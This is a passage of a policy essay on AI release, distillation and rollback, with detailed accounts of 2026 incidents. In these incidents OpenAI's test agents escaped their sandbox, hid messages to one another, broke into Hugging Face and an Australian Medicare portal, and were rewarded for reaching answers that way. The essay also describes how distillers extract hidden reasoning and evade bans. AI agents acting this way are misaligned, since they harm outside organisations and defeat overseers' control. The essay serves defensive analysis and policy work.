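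A more relevant doubt is how much distillation contributes. thezvi thinks Claude's answers clearly contributed to K3 but are far from the full explanation for it. A rough calculation supports him. Moonshot pretrained K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted had 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion, or 0.3% of K2's pretraining data. A small amount of well-chosen reasoning can still improve a model a great deal, as the experiment with 1,000 questions showed, but Moonshot had to build the model that could benefit from it. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips, which would help explain its progress.

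Chinese companies have a strong motive to distil. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that American export controls on chips have left them with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Copying another model's reasoning saves them some computing power, although they still need chips to train the student model.

The most popular evidence of distillation, that a Chinese model claims to be Claude or ChatGPT, is weak by itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. But the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a company that trains on web pages will pick some of it up without distilling anything.

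### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on Fable?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The September advisory repeated the claim and described the Fable data as significant. Neither statement included evidence that outsiders could check.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. Most accounts give K3's launch as 16 July. Xian also left out Fable's first release, from 9 June until Anthropic suspended it on 12 June. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable for about 18½ days before it launched K3. It promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, which left at most 11 more days to use Fable.

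Xian was right that nobody could pretrain a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in that time. But Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable's answers later, after pretraining. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May. If so, Fable's answers could have improved K3 but can't explain most of its ability.

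At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected about 4.6 million exchanges from Fable in 18½ days, more than Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Switching to a new model is also quick. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So Moonshot had enough time to collect a useful amount of data, and perhaps to train on it.

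There is little public evidence that it did so. Anthropic, which can see its own records, said in September that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests mostly to Opus models, and its account of Moonshot didn't mention Fable. Anthropic said one distillation case in its report involved Fable or a related model, but the only such case it described was Zhipu's. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 could be prompted to reproduce internal-looking version names for Claude, including one for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That suggests K3 learned from older Claude models. He also found that K3's hidden reasoning read more like that of OpenAI's models.

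thezvi suspects that Fable was the main Claude source. One hint he discusses is K3's reported weakness at hacking compared with its general programming, which would make sense if it had learned from a teacher that refused hacking requests. But Moonshot might just have trained it less on hacking. It seems very likely that K3 learned from Claude, and possible but unproven that it learned from Fable. The American government may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

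If Anthropic had never brought Fable back after June, Moonshot would have had access to it for three and a half days before launching K3, instead of 18½. At its average rate, Moonshot could still have collected about 875,000 exchanges in that time. Keeping Fable offline would therefore have prevented most of Fable's possible contribution to K3. Moonshot would probably still have produced K3, since it had its own pretrained model and other Claude models to learn from.

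### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between hosted and open-weight models shows roughly how long a withdrawn model's abilities would stay out of general circulation. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2026), quotes the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested models' hacking ability. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on exercises that required a long attack.

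K3's capability is harder to judge because sources disagree. Willison (2026) reported in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that, on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Moonshots Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) called it a Mythos-level model. thezvi disagrees and puts it about six months behind the best hosted models, and at least four. A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, fits that estimate. It placed K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

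Greenblatt estimated a lag of about eight months in pretraining, while thezvi thinks Moonshot is closer in the later stages, partly because of distillation. This fits the idea that distillation copies reasoning better than knowledge. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put China about four months behind overall but wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

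We can't tell from these lags how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Anthropic never offered Mythos to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. Yet Ruberry reports that by 30 September, less than six months after announcing the first version of Mythos, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled it in hacking ability. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled an American competitor's answers to hacking puzzles before releasing GLM-5.3. Even so, a rival can apparently match an ability within months without copying the model that first had it.

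### Can developers prevent copying?

Developers can look for accounts that behave like distillers and ban them, but distillers expect this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Checking customers' identities makes new accounts harder to open, though resellers also use credentials stolen from real companies. Information from other developers and cloud companies helps, since a distiller that loses access to one service often moves to another.

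Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning and prevents new customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could reveal the full reasoning. These measures also stop honest customers from checking the full reasoning, and they don't always work. One company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked for a larger campaign. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would be unfair to customers who were wrongly suspected and might rely on the worse answers.

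Safety classifiers may be the most direct way to stop others from copying a dangerous ability, because they can't copy answers that the model doesn't give. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the classifiers spoiled its results, according to Anthropic. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. A developer's safeguards therefore don't keep an ability from spreading if a rival's model, or one of the developer's own older models, has a similar ability and weaker safeguards.

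Developers can also be slow to notice distillation. OpenAI's account implies that the campaign it blamed on Moonshot ran for nearly four weeks before OpenAI stopped it completely. Microsoft took ten days to limit Bing Chat and OpenAI took five to roll back GPT-4o, but in those cases users were complaining in public, while distillers have good reason to keep quiet.

### How copying affects the value of withdrawal

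In the earlier calculation of a test's value, q was the probability that copies of a model persist after its developer withdraws it. Unless the model is stolen, this requires that somebody collect enough of its answers before the withdrawal and that the dangerous ability pass to the student model trained on them. Distillers can do the training after the withdrawal, using answers they saved or bought from resellers.

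A distiller that needs N exchanges to copy an ability and can obtain r a day has enough after N/r days. If N is one million, an invented figure, and r is Moonshot's average rate of 250,000 a day, that takes four days, or 40 if the developer blocks nine requests out of ten. A developer that can't stop distillation entirely can therefore still slow it enough for a quick withdrawal to be effective. But if the model stays on sale for a year, the distiller finishes in either case. The length of a release therefore matters a great deal for q, and it matters more for a narrow ability than for a broad one that takes far more exchanges to copy.

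The breadth of a release affects r. Distillers can hide among thousands of accounts when a model is open to everyone, but among very few when it is open only to a hundred known organisations. Anthropic saw no attempt to distil Mythos, which fits this, though it could have missed one made through stolen credentials. The number of companies trying also affects r, because the developer has to stop all of them.

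In the earlier example, where copies would do $1bn of harm and a test before release cost $5m, the test is worth running before an API release if q is more than about 20%. Distillers move to new models quickly, so a developer that plans to keep a strong model on general sale for months should probably assume that q is higher than that, unless its classifiers reliably keep the dangerous ability out of the model's answers.

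Supporters of lighter precaution can reply that copying only brings forward what rivals would achieve anyway. If an open-weight model would have the same ability within six months, the original developer is responsible only for the harm that copies do before then. If this cuts C from $1bn to $250m, q must be above about 78% for the $5m test to pay for itself. This is a good reply when rivals are close behind and the harm builds up gradually. It is weaker when people need those months to prepare, for instance to fix software flaws before attackers can find them.

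## Does rollback protect against catastrophic harm?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours of deciding to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this is little use if a single failure can kill thousands of people before the developer knows about it. A user may need only a few answers from the model to cause such harm. A model that operates software by itself may damage other organisations' systems, which its developer cannot repair. The damage may also happen during training or testing, before the model is released.

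### Help with biological weapons

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon contributes information, which the developer can't take back once the user has read it. Rollback therefore helps only if it happens before the user gets the last answer they need, even if the attack is a year away. During that year, the police might still catch the attacker or a supplier might refuse an order for dangerous materials, and a developer that keeps records could warn them.

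According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 has safeguards that block hacking and high-risk biology tasks, and Anthropic lifts these safeguards in Mythos 5. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. The article argues that when measurements are uncertain, developers tend to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. That bias would have mattered less here because Anthropic put protections in place for both known and novel weapons.

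Anthropic's less capable models pose smaller dangers, but still some. Anthropic judges that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and is uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have the expertise. This uncertainty makes it harder to rely on rollback, because an expert may be missing only one or two pieces of information, and their questions would look much like a legitimate scientist's.

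Anthropic gives several reasons for releasing models despite these risks. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than its most capable model at the time, and the model's card says catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low "given our current mitigations". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

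These reasons all concern what the model can do on the day of release and what the safeguards will block, not whether Anthropic can withdraw the model later. However, the comparison with earlier models is only as reliable as Anthropic's assessment of those models, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at one dangerous task.

The safeguards may also fail. *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (EIN Presswire, August 2025), an advocacy press release, quoted OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. OpenAI thought the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. British government testers had found several jailbreaks, including one that got past every layer of protection, which OpenAI was patching. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover other universal jailbreaks after release.

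A developer that hosts its model can patch a jailbreak, which is a real advantage. But the testers reported what they found, and someone who wanted a weapon wouldn't. A universal jailbreak might also give an attacker every answer they needed in an afternoon.

### Fast cyberattacks

A model can also give an attacker something they can keep after a rollback, such as a working method for exploiting a flaw in widely used software. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed that the time between a flaw being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's summary, and the time surely varies greatly between flaws. But even if the typical time were several days, OpenAI took about that long to roll back the flattering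 version of GPT-4o.

Withdrawing a model is more useful when the model itself carries out the attack, because the attack then needs the model to keep responding. Two incidents in 2026 show how long a developer can take to notice such an attack, even when its own staff are running the model.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking so it could see their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet.

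The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Some agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped through weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software, found login credentials that people had accidentally published, and searched Hugging Face for material about the test. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system, obtained more credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

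The agents also used the internal software service to leave messages for one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour over six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

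OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to break out of its sandbox after OpenAI accidentally gave it an impossible task. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

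On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, staff found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and on 9 July one did so by exploiting other weak points in the same service. Blocking the known routes hadn't changed the models' tendency to look for holes. OpenAI's review found that this tendency had grown during part of the research model's training, because some agents had earned rewards for answers they got that way.

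OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face's live systems to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI received an alarm about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July. It then told Hugging Face and began containment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

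These corrections came a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but they were worth making because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control. Switching off the first model wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuild parts of its infrastructure. It couldn't do this inside Hugging Face, which had to repair its own systems and replace its own credentials.

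OpenAI's account of May and June has had less outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. But the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

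### How OpenAI's agents reached Australian government websites

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing and found that its agents had already entered an Australian government system. On 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions, a task OpenAI meant it to do with published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government released to parliament, recounts that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

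According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

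Marles also said the agents' contact with three other public bodies appeared to be normal use of public information. But OpenAI gave a fuller account a few days later. At the health institute, attempts to get round the access controls had failed, and the material agents downloaded appeared to be public. At the Victorian health department, however, agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI couldn't tell how much of that information the department had meant to make available.

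OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The government's systems had not detected the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

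The table counts days from the agents' first access to each organisation's live systems.

| Event | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Containment | Began 20 July (9 days); research model stopped 25 July (14 days); last version shut down 29 July (18 days) | Repairs under way by 14 September (87 days) |

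The agent had presumably left the Medicare portal long before September. But the flaw it found was still there, so anyone else who discovered it could have used it during those 87 days.

OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". The investigation didn't settle whether the model had accessed credentials. The September email reported no evidence that it had, but OpenAI's public statement on 28 September included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An email in August with the same gaps would have let Services Australia start work a month sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as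 saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI has since introduced real-time monitoring of models in training. It used this monitoring to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is much sooner than 83 days, but a fast attack would be over well within 48 hours.

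The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. Under the plans, a new regulator would evaluate models independently, and developers would have to report such incidents promptly. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the regulator would oversee safety checks both during development and after release. A law that applied only from release would have missed both incidents.

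### What the incidents mean for testing before release

The two incidents pose problems for both sides of the argument about precaution. There was no release to reverse, so OpenAI's promise to correct released models protected nobody. But the Hugging Face attack came out of the kind of testing that critics of lighter precaution want. OpenAI was running a dangerous model without its usual safeguards to find out which ones it needed.

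Precaution has to cover the tests themselves, because a badly contained test can be more dangerous than a release with working safeguards. OpenAI has responded by restricting its research systems' access to the internet and running untrusted code in stronger sandboxes. It also plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

In these incidents, OpenAI chose the tasks, owned the computers, kept the records and could have stopped the agents at any time, yet it took nine days to connect its agents to an attack that the victim had already announced. It has less control over paying customers, who may hide what they are doing and run part of an attack on their own machines. A defender of hosting can fairly object that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well those safeguards work.

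### Can a provider cut off an attack partway through?

That objection leads to the best argument for relying on hosted access even when the stakes are very high, which is that large attacks take many steps. Someone who wants to make a weapon has to solve one practical problem after another, and an intruder has to find a way in, gain further access and locate something valuable. If the attacker depends on a hosted model throughout, the provider can examine every request and needs to recognise the danger only once to cut them off. The provider can't do this to someone who has downloaded the weights.

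Suppose an attack takes n steps, each lasting a time t, and the monitor has a chance c of flagging any one step. If the provider needs a time R to respond, a flag during the last R/t steps comes too late. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

(1 − c)^(n − R/t)

The numbers in these two examples are invented. Suppose a novice asks 20 questions about a weapon, three days apart, and a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each one. If the provider responds to a flag within a day, the novice has about a 13% chance of getting all the answers. Suppose instead that an automated cyberattack has 200 steps of one minute each, and the monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each one because most look harmless. If the provider takes an hour to respond, the attack has about a 24% chance of success. That chance rises to 82% if the response takes three hours, and monitoring can't stop the attack at all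 if it takes three and a half.

OpenAI now aims to respond to concerning activity in its research systems within about an hour. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule would have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

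OpenAI also tried its customer safeguards on the July test. Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and software that customers use cut the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. If that reduction had applied in July, about seven agents might have attacked Hugging Face instead of about 700.

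This is encouraging evidence, but OpenAI gathered it after the attack, when it already knew what had happened. Seven agents might also have been enough, because agents shared what they found and one success could help the rest. People saw the alarms in June and July but underestimated them. Better monitoring produces more alarms, so it will help only if staff are willing to interrupt work that usually turns out to be harmless.

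The calculation also assumes that each step gives the monitor an independent chance to detect the attacker. An attacker who can disguise one request can probably disguise them all, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did by splitting their work into innocent-looking tasks. If a quarter of attackers could evade the monitor completely, the chance of success in the cyber example with a one-hour response would rise from 24% to about 43%. An attacker could also spread the work across several accounts or providers, so that no provider sees the whole attack.

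A classifier that blocks an answer before it leaves the server avoids the delay entirely. Of the safeguards that hosting allows, it is the best suited to stopping fast attacks, and the developer has to build and test it before release. Monitoring is therefore a reason to host a dangerous model rather than publish its weights, but not a reason to do less work beforehand.

Supporters of lighter precaution also argue that attackers can often get similar help elsewhere, as with the weaker models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks. But this argument applies equally to models with published weights, so it doesn't show that rollback justifies lighter precaution. It also fails for the strongest models, which are the most likely to enable a catastrophe.

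### Which catastrophes leave time to respond

A provider's ability to intervene depends mostly on how long the attacker needs the model, and much less on how long the whole attack takes.

| Scenario | Time in which cutting off the model helps | Support for this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A novice seeks help with a biological weapon over many sessions | Perhaps weeks, until the last answer they need | Plausible reasoning, but no well-documented case |
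| An expert needs a few missing answers | Almost none | Plausible; Anthropic is unsure how much its models help experts |
| A user obtains a way to exploit widely used software and attacks without the model | None once they have it | Follows from how the help works; Burke's ten hours suggests that others would have little time to prepare |
| A model carries out a long intrusion itself | Hours to days | Good evidence from Hugging Face and the 2025 espionage campaign, though in both cases the attackers had already taken data |
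| Agents attack outside systems during training or testing | Until the developer stops the run | Well documented in 2026, but with limited damage |

The case for hosting is strongest for long intrusions. The attack on Hugging Face's live systems lasted about three days, and OpenAI could have prevented it by acting on what its staff had noticed in May or June. A provider with good monitoring and a firm rule about when to stop could plausibly have limited it to a few hours. But even a few hours of an attack on a hospital network or power grid could do very large harm.

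The evidence is weakest for biology, where people on both sides rely mainly on reasoning and tests. No real attack has shown whether a provider would recognise a determined attacker's questions in time. A developer can partly test this before release by having specialists pose as attackers and seeing how far they get. The results would be weak evidence about attackers cleverer than the specialists, but better than an assumption.

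None of the incidents above came close to a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that even poorly supervised agents usually do limited damage, because these agents were looking for test answers and statistics. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of such agents deliberately and in more sophisticated ways.

Monitoring could still reduce the amount of testing that is worth paying for. In the earlier example, a $5m test was worth about $50m before an API release if a faulty model could cause $2bn of one-off harm. Monitoring would have to stop about 90% of the attacks that could cause this harm before the test was no longer worth its price. If attacks succeeded 24% of the time, as in the cyber example, the test would still be worth about $12m. A developer that wanted to skip the test would need good evidence, before release, that its monitoring would stop more than about 90% of attacks.

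## Can a limited first release make rollback more reliable?

A developer that wants to rely on monitoring and rollback needs evidence that they work. It can gather some by opening the model to a small or vetted group first and widening access in steps. Limited release also reduces the harm a fault can do before the developer corrects it.

Suppose a fault causes harm in one of every million conversations. A service with 500 million conversations a day would have 500 cases a day, or 2,000 if the developer took four days to correct the fault. If only 1% of conversations used the new model, there would be 20 cases over the same four days. Rollback can't undo the harm in any of these cases, but a limited release reduces their number. However, a developer is also less likely to notice 20 cases than 2,000.

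### From canary releases to GPT-2

Software companies used canary releases long before chatbots. In a canary release, a company sends a small share of its traffic to a new version. If the new version crashes more often than the old one, the company sends everyone back to the old one. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) describes canary releases and A/B tests as best practice. An algorithm can make the decision, for example by gradually sending more traffic to whichever version does better.

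These methods need a reliable sign that something has gone wrong, and Arnold and colleagues warn that AI models often lack one. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice seems to be working normally, without the error message that a crashing program leaves. They suggest training a second model to estimate how accurate the first is on real traffic, and tracking measures such as sales or customer satisfaction. Satisfaction would have been a poor way to detect GPT-4o's flattery, which did well in OpenAI's A/B test because people liked it.

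OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the second in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing people found GPT-2's text and how extremists might adapt the model.

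By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. But because it was publishing weights, it couldn't see what people did with their copies or take them back, though it could pause between releases. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of the full-sized model in August, which gave OpenAI less reason to wait.

A developer that intends to publish weights can first offer the model through an API. Casper and colleagues include this approach among the open technical problems for open-weight models, because a developer that sees unexpected uses can still change its safeguards or its plans. Limited release can therefore help with open-weight models as well as hosted ones, but only a host can roll a model back after full release.

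### How many conversations does a trial need?

If a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that a trial of n conversations includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, a trial of 300,000 has about a 26% chance of including a case. It takes 3 million conversations to raise that chance to about 95%.

A harm may still occur even if a trial finds no cases of it. To see how common it could be, we can solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the rate at which a trial of size n would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. For small p, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

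| Conversations in the trial | Chance of at least one case, if the true rate is one in a million | Highest plausible rate if the trial has no cases | Cases a day at that rate, with 500 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 26% | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 500 |
| 30 million | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million | 50 |

The calculation assumes that somebody recognises every case. If monitoring recognises only one in ten, a trial of 3 million conversations is only as informative as a perfectly monitored trial of 300,000. It has a 26% chance of revealing the harm, and if nobody recognises a case during the trial, there could still be 5,000 a day after full release. Recognising ten times as many of the cases would help as much as making the trial ten times larger.

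The calculation also treats conversations as independent, which they aren't if the harm depends on who the user is. Suppose a chatbot is dangerous to only one user in 100,000, perhaps someone on the edge of a psychotic episode. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including any such person, however many conversations each user has.

If a company's chatbot handles 500 million conversations a day, a trial covering 1 per cent of them would pass 3 million in under 15 hours. A vetted group of 200 organisations, each holding 100 conversations a day, would need 150 days. The company with the popular chatbot should worry more about whether anyone would recognise the harm than about the size of its trial.

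A limited release detects harms by letting them happen. If one conversation in a million causes harm, a trial of 3 million conversations will include about three harmful ones on average. That may be acceptable if the harm is an insult or bad advice, but not if it is a pandemic. For catastrophic misuse, a developer therefore needs to choose who gets access and what the model will do for them, as well as keeping the trial small.

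### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held back in 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. It didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It intended to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing any model as capable as Mythos to the public.

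On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It wrote in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners.

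Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from trusting only a handful of organisations with a Mythos-level model to releasing one publicly in less than three months. Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months and they were now robust enough, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It had also doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the last piece of work was really finished that week or whether the 2 June statement was already out of date.

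The US government also began to influence who got access first. On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). The company expected to widen access within weeks.

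OpenAI chose its own restrictions for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release Astra soon, with safeguards against such uses. The advanced cyber features would go first to a small group of alpha testers, then to customers of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Fortune (2026) described the alpha testers as a handful of partners.

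On 30 September, Google also initially withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers of a more permissive programme, Daybreak Red.

In October Anthropic made its early-access scheme permanent. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, while the models on general sale still block most cyber work. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest tier. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes the conditions of access. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to individual researchers. The middle tier adds simulated attacks on systems with their owners' consent, and only organisations can apply. The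 top tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Most members must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for abuse.

An access tier that the developer doesn't plan to open to everyone is a lasting precaution rather than a trial. The developer relies less on rollback because the public never gets the most dangerous abilities.

### What the early users found

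Project Glasswing produced a lot of public evidence, but almost all of it is about other companies' software. Anthropic's 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in the browser two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update doesn't describe any fault that partners found in Mythos itself.

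The partners did give others some time to prepare. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, but they had fixed only 75 by 22 May. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Fable 5 reached the public 18 days after the update, with classifiers meant to keep it from exploiting the remaining flaws.

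A limited release tests a safeguard only if the early users' model includes it. The Glasswing partners were using a model without the same restrictions, so the limited stage didn't test those classifiers on them. Amazon, one of the original partners, found a way past the classifiers within two days of the public launch. If Anthropic had given Fable to the partners a week before releasing it to everyone, Amazon might well have found the bypass then, and Anthropic could have fixed it without a recall. Anthropic had already tested the classifiers with private testers and two governments, but giving the partners the actual product first would have delayed the public launch by only a week.

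GPT-6 Cyber is the best public example of early use changing a model's protections. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's more permissive models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing devices that protect electrical circuits, and OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The article doesn't describe the change, so its effect is hard to judge.

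OpenAI apparently hasn't published what Astra's alpha testers found, but its announcement included results from its own tests. In one, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, if OpenAI ran 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%. That would be far lower than Sol's, but too high for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

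### Where limited release falls short

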